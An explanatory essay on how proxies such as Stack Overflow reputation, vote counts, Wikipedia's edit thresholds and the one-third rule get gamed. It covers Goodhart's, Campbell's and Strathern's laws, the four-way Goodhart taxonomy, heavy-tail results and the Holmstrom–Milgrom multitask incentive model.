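# How vote counts, activity counts and quotas get gamed when they decide who has influence

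## Proxies for merit and the influence they confer

Online platforms and many older institutions decide who gets influence by counting things such as votes received, edits made, cases closed or papers cited. This works as long as the count tracks the quality the institution cares about. But once the count decides the reward, people have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest, and it becomes a worse guide to quality. Social scientists call this pattern Goodhart's law, and exploiting it is commonly called gaming.

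Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched in 2008, gives members influence under a simple, public rule. Members vote one another's questions and answers up or down, and the votes add up to a score called reputation (karma on Reddit and some other sites). According to Spolsky's essay *A Dusting of Gamification*, on the blog Joel on Software, an upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points. A downvote takes away 2, and the voter loses 1, to discourage careless downvoting. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) lists the powers that members gain with more points. They can flag a bad post at 15, edit anybody's question or answer at 2,000, vote to close a question at 3,000 and vote to delete one at 10,000.

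Merit is the quality an institution wants to reward but cannot observe directly. On Stack Overflow, it is something like sound judgement about programming and about what makes a useful post. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for merit, such as reputation on Stack Overflow. Influence is the visibility, voting power, moderation rights or access to restricted pages that the institution hands out, or the money and standing that lead to these. An allocation rule turns a person's proxy score into influence. Stack Overflow uses a threshold rule, which grants a privilege once a user's reputation passes a fixed number.

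The company's early FAQ described reputation as "a (very) rough measurement" of how much the community trusts a member. It is rough partly because the privileges call for different skills from those that earn the points. Someone who explains Python well, for example, will eventually get to vote on closing other people's questions. Codidact, a rival network of question-and-answer sites, designed its rule to address this problem. Its announcement *Coming soon* promised members abilities that depend on their record in related tasks, not on one answer having "hit the Reddit jackpot".

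### Why institutions count

Institutions usually have to make decisions before merit is clear. A journal editor would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but nobody knows yet. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* uses this case to explain that proxies diverge from the goals behind them because institutions have limited time and resources, and so rely on correlations, rules of thumb and samples. They often pick a proxy because it is convenient. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index (a scientist has an index of h if h of their papers have at least h citations each) as something anyone could easily calculate from a citation database, and *Building less-flawed metrics* concludes that the available data largely dictated the choice.

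Judging people or contributions one by one also takes a lot of work. Stack Overflow members with fewer than 2,000 points can only suggest edits to other people's posts, and each suggestion generally needs two approving votes from reviewers (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*). The paper's dataset contains about four million suggestions made up to May 2023, or roughly eight million reviewing decisions at two votes each. Once a member reaches 2,000 points, the site relies on the score instead and publishes their edits without review.

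A published number also looks impartial, and to some extent it is. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the social psychologist Donald Campbell discussed welfare and education programmes that had more applicants than places. He recommended admitting people strictly by a score because this was cheap and fairer than the usual procedure, and reported that administrators resisted because they like to make exceptions even to rules they wrote themselves. The score did not have to be accurate for his purpose, which was to evaluate the programme afterwards, and a score with no reliability at all would work like a lottery. A rule can therefore bind officials and treat every applicant alike while selecting people without any regard to merit.

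Thresholds do harm even when nobody games them, since they keep out newcomers who would have done well. Stack Overflow long required 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote. In November 2025 it announced wider access to "free votes", which let new members vote before they have earned the points (Stack Overflow, 2025). Its *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) conceded that reputation gates had once been practical against spam but now "work against" its effort to be open. Early the next year it dropped the 20-point requirement for public chat rooms (Stack Overflow, 2026). Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) reports that Reddit also wants to rely less on karma and account age, which had been turning away genuine new users, and more on built-in systems against abuse.

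Changes like these bear on what theorists call commitment, the designer's ability to set a rule in advance and keep to it even when later data make a change tempting. A platform that revises its thresholds whenever they work badly can correct mistakes, but its members have to guess which rule will apply by the time they have enough points to qualify.

### Kinds of allocation rule

The same reputation score can give users different powers, depending on the thresholds a site sets. Apache Answer is open-source software for running question-and-answer sites, and its *Permission* lists three ready-made sets of thresholds. In the set for private teams, users need one point to upvote a question or create a new tag. In the set for mature communities, they need 15 points to upvote and 1,500 to create a tag. Downvoting takes 125 points in all three. An administrator can change who holds power by picking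 another set in the settings.

Other designs limit how quickly success adds to a member's influence. On TopAnswers, another question-and-answer site, members vote by awarding stars to posts, and the number they can award grows with the number they have received. According to James Douglas, everyone starts with one star to give per post, somebody who has received 10 stars can give up to two, somebody with 100 can give up to three, and so on. Stack Overflow's version for workplaces limits the points a member can gain from votes to 200 a day, according to Stack Internal's *Reputation and voting*. Accepted answers and bounties (points that an asker offers for a good answer) do not count towards the limit.

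| Kind of rule | How it works | Platform | What it grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A privilege opens once the count passes a fixed number | Stack Overflow | Editing anyone's posts without review, at 2,000 reputation |
| Proportional reward | Each counted act earns the same amount | Stack Overflow | Two reputation points per accepted suggested edit |
| Ranking | People or posts compete for position by score | Stack Overflow | A place near the top of the page for the answers with most votes |
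| Weighted vote | A higher score makes each vote count for more | TopAnswers | Up to two stars per post after receiving 10, up to three after 100 |
| Cap | Gains stop counting beyond a limit | Stack Internal | At most 200 points a day from votes |

The form of the rule determines where an extra point is worth having. Under a threshold, the point that carries someone over the line is worth a great deal and the next one hardly anything. Stack Overflow's *Membership Has Its Privileges* (2010) quotes a user, Benjamin Dumke, on people who had "eagerly been awaiting" crossing a "magical" border and then rushed to use powers they did not understand. The company responded with a page that shows members their percentage progress towards each privilege, together with an automatic message of congratulation. This taught people how to use the powers, but it also made the thresholds more conspicuous as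 targets. The incentive disappears once members have earned every privilege. The essay *The meristocracy theory of community* (2019) observes that the community's votes then stop mattering to their position, and the site runs more like an aristocracy.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. In a short account that a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years, but that the breakdown seemed most extreme for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He stated this as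 a law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

Goodhart made the remark half in jest, and he says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, which Radix UK's *Big data* quotes, he noted that he is better known for this "throwaway line" than for hundreds of more serious articles. In a version from his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, which the profile *Charles Goodhart* quotes, he omits "tend to" and writes that the regularity on which a government relies "will collapse".

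Campbell arrived at his law from a different direction, by asking how governments could learn whether their reforms had worked. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". To this he joined a further claim, that the indicator will also be more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He had given a version of the paper in Hungary in 1974, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that his law arguably has precedence over Goodhart's. (Their own contribution was to sort such failures into four mechanisms.)

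Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. In one of his examples, from Chicago, vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, so people had long tried to corrupt the voting figures. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

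The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." It appears on page 308 of *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that Strathern was writing about examination results. The more everyone comes to expect a good result, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

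The three statements describe different failures, though people often treat them as one. Goodhart's law concerns a regularity that breaks down. Applied to Stack Overflow, it predicts that reputation will track good judgement less closely once reputation brings power. Campbell's law concerns a corrupted process, so it predicts damage to the site itself, such as worse answers and careless voting, which could happen even if the ranking of members stayed roughly right. Strathern's sentence emphasises the moment when people start aiming at the number. It is the most sweeping of the three, since it leaves no room for a measure that gets somewhat worse but remains useful. Campbell's wording, with its "the more", allows for degrees, which suits the study of allocation rules better because designers can choose how much depends on a count. The short note *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*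 quotes the remark that people in technology who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell, yet it gives Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's law, which shows how thoroughly the names have been confused.

### What people do when a count pays

A person can raise their score by doing more of the work it is supposed to reward, by shifting effort towards what the institution counts and away from what it doesn't, or by faking the count. If a programmer who wants reputation writes more and better answers, the reward has worked as intended. Gaming means raising one's score without raising the merit it is meant to measure, so only the second and third methods are gaming.

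People can shift their effort toward what is counted without being dishonest or falsifying any figures. Campbell describes an employment office, studied by the sociologist Peter Blau, that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led them to hold quick interviews that did little good. When staff were rated by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the applicants who most needed help.

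Small edits on Stack Overflow may be a milder instance. An accepted edit earns points, and *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) lists trivial edits among the ways people collect them. Shanto and colleagues read a random sample of 690 rejected edits and judged that 52.61 per cent offered little substantive improvement; minor formatting changes alone accounted for 35.94 per cent. This is limited evidence of gaming, because the study did not examine motives, and a beginner who tidies a code block may just want to help. Reviewers also rejected only about 16 per cent of all suggestions on their merits, so trivial rejected edits make up roughly 8 per cent of the total. However, the sample leaves out the trivial edits that reviewers accepted, which are the ones that earned points.

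A faked count no longer measures what it was meant to measure. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Campbell, drawing on Jerome Skolnick's fieldwork, reports that officers left complaints unrecorded or recorded them only after solving the crime. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which Skolnick believed they had not committed. A University of Bonn (2023) interview describes an older case in colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid a reward for each rat's tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, presumably because the catchers had left them alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

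Online, people usually fake merit by manufacturing votes. Members of a voting ring agree to vote for one another, and in a Sybil attack one person acts through many accounts. Real, separate people can also vote insincerely, for example by marking down a good answer because it competes with their own. Theorists call a voting rule strategyproof if nobody can improve their own outcome by voting insincerely.

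Real work is harder to distinguish from shifted effort than from fraud. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which most observers thought scandalous. Campbell wrote that it was still under debate whether drilling the children on similar items from other tests would have been acceptable. He thought test scores were a fair indicator of achievement when teachers aimed at general competence, but a poor one when the score itself was the goal.

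Counts can also encourage good work. In Spolsky's essay, an upvote moves a useful answer towards the top of the page and shows its author that the effort helped someone, which he compares to a cook hearing a compliment on dinner. Reddit's early karma gave its holders no powers, but people still liked earning it. Spolsky credits reputation with "a tremendous amount of good behavior", though he also says that a downvote can feel like a slap in the face and that the scoring has put off many programmers, disproportionately those from underrepresented groups. He gives no measurements, so these claims rest mainly on his experience as a founder of Stack Overflow.

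People who game reputation on Stack Overflow are probably tempted less by the points than by what the points bring. Users with enough reputation gain moderation powers, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues write that programmers take part in such forums partly to win recognition from peers and hiring organisations. Spolsky calls gamification "a very weak force". Nobody learns French for the sake of points in a language app, he says, though somebody already learning French may open the app daily to keep up a streak. That is plausible for a number that is only displayed beside a name, but a weak force is unlikely to explain why people organised voting rings on Stack Overflow.

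## Four ways a vote count stops tracking merit

Suppose a question-and-answer site gives its most upvoted members the power to close other people's questions. A few years later, somebody reviews the closures and finds that these members judge questions worse than their vote totals suggested. Cheating is one possible cause, but votes can stop tracking merit in at least four ways, and three of them require no dishonesty.

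Scott Garrabrant named the four ways regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and he and Manheim gave each a simple model. In their set-up, a regulator pursues a goal by accepting every case whose metric reaches a cut-off, as a site does under a threshold rule. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by this optimisation, in the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric.

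### Regressional: high totals contain luck

Write V for a member's votes, M for merit and N for noise, meaning everything else that moved the votes, such as the hour of posting or a link from a popular site. The model is

V = M + N

Choose units in which merit and noise both average zero and have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Suppose also that both follow the normal bell curve and that they are independent, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Now take a member whose votes are 4 units above average. Merit and noise have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so the best guess divides the 4 equally between them, which makes 2 units of merit and 2 of luck. In general,

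E[M | V = v] = v × Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(N))

where the left-hand side is the average merit of members with v votes, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal variances the fraction is one half.

The voters in this example were sincere and the count was unbiased, so a member of merit 0.7 would score 0.7 on average if the vote were repeated many times. Eric Neyman, in *How much do you believe your results?* (2023), does the same calculation for an imaginary government programme that tests health treatments, then makes the trials noisier. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 has a variance of 9, so a treatment's expected quality falls to one tenth of its score. A treatment that scores 10, as about one in a thousand would, has an expected quality of 1, which is better than about 84 per cent of treatments but hardly exceptional.

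Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because no metric is exact. It is also mild in the simple case. A member with more votes still has higher expected merit than a member with fewer, so a site with no other information should promote the members with the most votes, but it should expect their merit to fall somewhat short of what their votes suggest.

A higher score can imply lower expected merit when some totals are noisier than others and the site cannot tell which. This might happen if some members write on topics that occasionally reach a huge audience. Neyman supposes that half the cases have noise of 1 and half have noise of 3. A very high score then probably came from the noisy half and deserves a heavy discount. A score of 2.5 implies an expected merit of about 0.64, while a score of 4.5 implies only about 0.52. Beyond that, expected merit starts to climb again.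 In a version where noise varies smoothly from case to case and has no ceiling, expected merit peaks at a score of about 2.8 and falls for all higher scores.

### When extreme scores bring no extra merit

Neyman's last case is an instance of a more general problem that Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas examined in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). Their answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare, which happens very fast under a normal distribution. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred reach five. A very high vote total therefore most likely reflects both considerable merit and considerable luck, because an enormous amount of either alone would be much rarer.

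A heavy-tailed distribution thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. Under most such distributions, the higher a value already is, the less extra luck it takes to go slightly higher. A huge total then usually has one huge component, and if noise has the heavier tail, that component is noise.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a precise version. Merit and noise must be independent, and merit must have a finite average. The noise must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed: two independent draws add up to more than some very high level about twice as often as a single draw exceeds it, which is to say that one draw does nearly all the work. Finally, merit must have a much thinner tail than noise. Formally, for some p greater than 1, the ratio t^p × P(M > t) / P(N > t) goes to zero as t grows. Under these conditions

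E[M | M + N ≥ t] → E[M] as t → ∞

So members a site picks for astronomically high totals have, on average, the same merit as members picked at random. In the example Kwa and Thomas plot, expected merit rises under mild selection, then falls back as selection gets stronger.

The reverse also holds. If the noise has a tail thinner than any exponential, as normal noise does, and merit has no upper limit, then expected merit grows without limit as the cut-off rises. (The word "catastrophic" drew an objection from a reader, who pointed out that ending up where you started is not very bad. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a system that loses an old skill entirely when it learns a new one.)

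Two papers work out related cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) mostly keeps the independence assumption and varies the shapes of the distributions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption.

| Merit | Noise | Expected merit as the cut-off rises | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
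| Normal, more spread out than the noise | Normal, whether or not it correlates with merit | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Uniform between two limits | Exponential, independent of merit | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Much thinner tail than the noise | Subexponential, independent of merit | Ends at the average | Kwa and colleagues |
| Normal | Unbiased, but affecting only people of middling merit | Ends at the average | Kwa and colleagues |
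| Exponential | Power law, with the largest errors going to people of low merit | Falls to the lowest possible value | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective an institution can safely be. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than merit has, the correlation between score and merit can turn negative among the top scorers. Their rule of thumb is to avoid selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across everybody. Even with a correlation as high as 0.9, that means selecting at least about the top 49 per cent. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the noise were normally distributed, the same institution could be far more selective.

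### Do vote counts meet these conditions?

A site has only so many voters, so strictly speaking no vote count is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over that range. Vote counts are a plausible candidate. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, describes how showing popular posts to more people multiplies their lead, which spreads the scores further apart and leaves many posts ignored. Repeated multiplication by chance factors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which is subexponential.

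Chance can have a large effect on vote counts. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) looked at articles that entered the main ranking of Hacker News, a site for technology links, with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Their starting position depended on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

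The independence condition looks much less likely to hold, because exposure mostly multiplies whatever appeal a post has, while the theorem concerns noise that adds to merit. If votes equal merit times exposure, and exposure is lognormal and independent of merit, then taking logarithms gives a sum with normal noise, so a higher count always predicts higher merit, however lopsided the totals. So a graph in which a few members hold most of the votes does not by itself show that selecting top members is pointless.

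Luck also affects some people more than others. Stoddard describes the MusicLab experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who sent visitors to separate copies of a music site and let each copy develop its own download chart. The same song could top one chart and go nearly unnoticed in another. Better songs did better on average, but luck greatly affected all but the very best and very worst. This somewhat resembles the fourth row of the table, where error affects only people of middling merit. But in the mathematical example, middling cases reach scores that excellent ones almost never do, and nothing in Stoddard's summary suggests that middling songs outdid the best ones in this way.

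Stoddard's fairly reassuring estimates put the correlation between an article's score and its estimated quality at about 0.8 on Hacker News and as low as 0.54 in parts of Reddit. Quality here means the votes an article would have received if the same number of people had seen each article with its score hidden, so a crowd-pleasing joke could rate highly. The figures therefore measure how far visibility and imitation distort voting, not whether unbiased votes would reward good judgement.

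The theorem describes what happens as the cut-off rises without limit. A site that grants a power at 2,000 points, a total that diligent members can expect to reach, is far from that extreme, so the gentle early part of the curve applies. Rankings are more exposed, because only a handful of people or posts come first. Members' totals also add up many posts, so luck tends to average out over a long record if the luck on each post has a light tail. If it has a heavy tail, one lucky post can account for most of the total, which was Codidact's complaint about Reddit jackpots.

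 Even so, the findings on visibility make heavy-tailed luck likely enough that a site should not assume the mild case.

### Extremal: the top members are a different kind of member

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also thought the independence assumption implausible because people usually worry that a proxy will behave differently in unfamiliar situations, which random noise does not capture. Kwa and Thomas acknowledge in the post that independence fails in real life. One of them told another reader that they considered the extremal case more important overall, though the post was not meant to model it.

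Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy takes values far outside the range in which anyone observed its relationship to merit. The designers of the site that hands out closing powers probably saw that ordinary members with 300 votes judged questions better than those with 30, and inferred that members with 30,000 would be better still, though their sample contained nobody with that many.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, the designers fit too simple a model. They draw a straight line through a relationship that really bends, and the bend is too slight to notice among ordinary members. In the other, the relationship itself changes at some point a:

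M = V + x if V ≤ a, and M = V + y if V > a

The terms x and y are different error terms. The paper illustrates this with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. On the site, the members above the threshold a might mostly be people who quickly answer hundreds of easy questions, which is little evidence that they can judge which questions deserve closing.

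The designers can use ordinary members' data to calculate the right discount for regressional error. The same calculation gives the wrong answer for extremal error, and they would discover this only by looking directly at how the top members judge questions.

### Causal: raising the votes leaves merit where it was

Suppose a site's operators notice that its best judges have many votes and decide that the site needs more members with many votes. They add a banner asking readers to upvote. Totals rise, but nobody's judgement improves, because merit had been causing the votes and the banner raises the votes directly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator sets the vote count to a chosen value, and the count then carries no information about merit. If the banner raises only some members' totals, the count carries less information than before.

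The site can also weaken the link between votes and judgement by changing something that causes votes. Good judges may write clearly, and clear writing may attract votes. If the site gives everyone a template that makes any answer look clear, votes stop reflecting that difference between members. Alternatively, experience may produce both votes and judgement. If the site admits only experienced programmers, the remaining differences in votes come from other things, and votes correlate less with judgement. Causal Goodhart can therefore occur even when the average member's judgement improves.

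Designers can make this mistake even when they understand the causes, because their own action changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to building so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind. A site avoids the problem if it only selects members with many votes and does nothing to raise anyone's total.

### Adversarial: somebody else wants the power

A software company would like the site's closers to favour its product. It can help its supporters collect votes, though it cannot make them better judges. Manheim and Garrabrant model the site's metric as V = M + X, where M is merit and X is any source of votes unrelated to merit. They model the company's metric as W × X, where W is how useful a member is to the company. The company backs members for whom W × X is high, who are loyal and have many unearned votes. Even if loyalty is unrelated to votes across the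 whole membership, loyal members are now overrepresented among those above the cut-off for becoming closers. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the case closest to Campbell's law.

In a second version, called the cobra effect after a story about people breeding snakes to collect a bounty, the regulator itself creates the motive. A member who used to care only about helping beginners now also cares about V, because V brings power. The member looks for some cause of votes that the designers ignored and uses it to raise V, such as the time of posting, a flattering tone, or an agreement with friends to vote for one another.

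People who game a vote count can exploit any of the other three mechanisms. They can add noise, push totals into a range where votes no longer track merit, or change the count directly.

### What exists before anyone reacts

Regressional error is present from the first vote and matters as soon as a site selects on the total. Extremal error also needs only selection, but it doesn't show until the site selects beyond the range it has studied. Both can occur even if no member knows the rule. Causal failure begins when the site acts to raise the count or something that affects it. Adversarial failure requires other people who know or guess what the site rewards, so it is the only one of the four that keeping the rule secret could prevent, and only while the rule stays secret.

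If top-voted members are mediocre judges, luck alone may explain it, so this is weak evidence of gaming. A stronger test compares the same count before and after it began to give members power, or compares members just below a threshold with those who have just crossed it.

### Objections to the classification

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure was imperfect before anyone aimed at it. In the simple case the measure gets no worse at the top, where every extra vote still predicts the same extra merit. The essay would restrict the term to failures beyond this irreducible error. Dan Davies's *goodhart as epistemologist* gives this some historical support. In his account, Goodhart was talking about steering by a proxy for something that can't be observed directly. A thermostat, by contrast, targets the temperature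 itself, and the temperature remains a good measure. Davies also treats gaming as a separate and more general problem, which would put the adversarial class partly outside the law as well. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

The regressional class has a reasonable defence, however. In the worked example, the correlation between votes and merit is 0.71 across all members but only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent by votes. A site that promotes that group and then ranks its members by votes will learn little about their merit. The essay mentions this weaker correlation and sets it aside as not what Garrabrant meant, but Manheim and Garrabrant's definition describes a weaker relationship among the selected. The heavy-tail theorem strengthens the defence, because under its conditions noise alone can destroy the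 value of selection.

The same essay calls the adversarial class too broad and suggests dividing it by what is wrong with the incentive. The reward may peak in the wrong place. It may peak in the right place but push people the wrong way locally, as a tax that jumps at a certain income does. Or the person being assessed may control the report. Manheim replied that the joint paper had already described this class as the least clear of the four and said it needed more work, which a later paper on interactions among several parties attempts. The later paper's main claim is that every such failure is one of the single-actor failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That fits the vote example, where the company succeeded by adding noise to the count.

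The boundary between honest and adversarial cases is blurred. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* considers a person who gains status and is then agreed with more often. The case seems adversarial if people flatter deliberately and regressional if they defer without meaning to. Votes for a well-known member of a site could be either, and the count looks the same. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* proposes sorting the causes by the three categories in its title instead. The older division has a practical advantage for site designers because it separates errors that better statistics can correct from those that depend on what the site or its members do next.

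## Activity counts, thresholds and quotas

Activity counts, such as edits made, packages published or papers posted, are especially easy to game because people can raise them alone and as fast as they can work, while raising a vote total requires votes from other accounts. Activity counts also cause trouble when nobody cheats, as at an employment office that rated its staff by cases handled. An economic model helps to explain how much reward a count deserves.

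### Why rewarding quantity costs quality

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Economic models of the time usually gave an employee a single task, so a stronger incentive could only produce more work, and the problem opponents feared could not arise. The paper's model gives the employee several tasks that compete for the same hours.

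Their model carries over to a volunteer on a wiki, who can make more edits or better ones. The site can count edits but has no measure of quality. It gives some reward for each counted edit, in access or standing where an employer would pay money. Past a certain point, the volunteer finds each kind of work more tiring the more of it they do, and settles on whatever mix suits them best at that reward. The designers can foresee this reaction, so they look for the reward that brings the greatest total benefit after subtracting the volunteer's effort and the cost of bearing risk. The best reward per unit, a, is

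a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the site of a little more quantity, and B₂ is the value of a little more quality. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on quantity makes work on quality, and C₂₂ is how quickly quality work gets harder by itself. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the quality the volunteer gives up for each extra unit of quantity, so the numerator is the value of the extra quantity minus the value of the quality it displaces. The denominator lowers the reward further when the count is noisy (σ² is the variance of its error), when the volunteer dislikes risk (r), and when counted work quickly gets more tiring (the last bracket).

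If the count is perfectly accurate, σ² is zero and only the top line matters. If a unit of quantity is worth 1, a unit of quality is worth 2, and each extra unit of quantity displaces 0.3 units of quality, the best reward is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If it displaces 0.5, the best reward is zero, and beyond that the site would do better to penalize quantity. If practice on small edits instead makes careful edits easier, C₁₂ is negative and the site should reward quantity at more than its own value.

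So a count can be exact and still not be worth rewarding. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concludes that an employer can encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for it directly, however poor the measure, or by paying less for the work that competes with it. If there is no measure of quality, only the second option is available.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner could pay a bonus for finishing on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without these, and that people enjoy working up to a point. Without a bonus, the builder doesn't mind how to divide the hours and divides them as the owner asks. With any bonus, the builder spends every hour on finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a flat fee, even if the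 builder doesn't mind risk. They think this is why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

Real people do not switch over so completely, and volunteers rarely take instructions. But the assumption that people enjoy working up to a point fits volunteers at least as well as builders. Most people who edit a wiki would probably do it without a reward for each edit, so a site that stops rewarding edit counts should lose less work than a factory that stops paying by the piece.

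### Wikipedia's 500 edits

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit most of its articles, but it reserves some pages, many of them on bitterly disputed subjects, for "extended confirmed" accounts. Since 2016 the software has granted this status automatically to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits. In May 2025 about 11,400 pages, including about 7,800 articles, could be edited only with this status. Any saved change counts as one edit, whether it moves a comma or rewrites an article.

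Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement log, where administrators record penalties in disputed topics, includes several cases from 2025 that involve gaming extended confirmed status. On 5 January, administrators removed the status from one editor, who could ask for it back after making 500 "substantive" edits outside the Arab–Israeli conflict. In February, they blocked another editor for a week for gaming the status and then going straight to the article on the Yom Kippur War. A week later, they indefinitely blocked an editor who had lost the status for gaming and kept editing restricted pages. In April, they barred an editor from the Arab–Israeli topic until that editor gained the status, and added that gaming it would break the ban.

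The January penalty still required 500 edits but changed which edits counted. Suppose a trivial edit takes half a minute, and a substantive one, which involves finding a source and writing a sentence or two from it, takes ten minutes. Then 500 trivial edits take about 4 hours, and 500 substantive ones take about 83. An editor can therefore game the count and get the status with a twentieth of the work it is supposed to represent. Revoking the status raises the work required to the full 83 hours, but only if somebody checks that the new edits are substantive, which is the labour that the automatic count was saving.

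Raising the threshold does little to stop gaming, for the same reason. Reaching 1,000 edits would take someone gaming the count 4 more hours and a careful newcomer 83 more.

Wikipedia editors debated alternatives to the threshold for extended confirmed status in *Extended confirmed definition* (2025), a request for comment, which is the site's procedure for settling a question by public discussion. The proposal was to keep the 500-edit requirement but lengthen the wait from 30 days to 90. Supporters cited figures showing that the median account with the status had taken about a year to earn it. Only 2.5 per cent of accounts that administrators never blocked had earned it by the end of their first month, compared with almost 10 per cent of blocked accounts. More than a third of accounts that made 500 edits in their first month ended up blocked, often because they belonged to people evading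 an earlier ban. About 13 per cent of all accounts with the status were blocked.

Speed is evidently a warning sign, but it does not prove gaming, since nearly two-thirds of the fast accounts stayed unblocked. A person who spreads 500 pointless edits over a year is also hard to distinguish from other editors in these figures.

One participant wanted to raise the required number of edits to 1,000 and leave the waiting period unchanged. They argued that Wikipedia would then at least get 1,000 useful edits from a troublemaker before the block, and that anyone who made that many in their first month would stand out. The proposer answered that people with many accounts use a script to make the edits and would just run it for longer. About a third of the honest editors who have reached 500 edits have never reached 1,000. Another participant suggested as a general principle that a site should raise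 whichever requirement is easy for legitimate users to meet and hard for abusers, and thought that in this case it was the waiting period.

Waiting periods have weaknesses too. Opponents of a longer wait said that anyone willing to make 500 edits and wait a month would also wait three, so disruption would return to its old level after a 60-day lull. Several also pointed out that Wikipedia keeps the technical records that help investigators link accounts, such as IP addresses, for only 90 days. A longer wait could let the evidence expire just as an account became dangerous. Waiting periods also do little to hinder people who open spare accounts long before they need them.

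### The one-third rule

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that organisations rely on constraints when performance is hard to assess. It is very hard to assess whether an editor is being fair about a war, but easy to calculate what share of their edits concern it.

In January 2025 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors that rules on the site's worst disputes, created a restriction of this kind for the Arab–Israeli conflict. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) quotes the rule, under which a restricted editor may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30-day period to pages on the conflict. Only edits to articles, drafts and their discussion pages count.

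By early October 2025 administrators had placed at least five editors under the rule, according to the enforcement log. One of them came under it in June, and by mid-August 45 of that editor's 64 counted edits, or 70 per cent, were on the conflict. An administrator banned the editor from the subject until 13 September, when the share would have fallen back to zero. To keep all 45 edits and stay within the rule, the editor needed 90 edits elsewhere but had made 19. Making the other 71 at half a minute each would have taken about 36 minutes.

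The editor did not do this, and in September administrators imposed another ban for repeated violations. But someone who pads their record enough stays below a third, so there is no violation to log. The log is therefore evidence that the rule catches people who ignore it, but not of how many have got round it. An editor could also combine several changes into one large edit, since the rule counts edits, not words.

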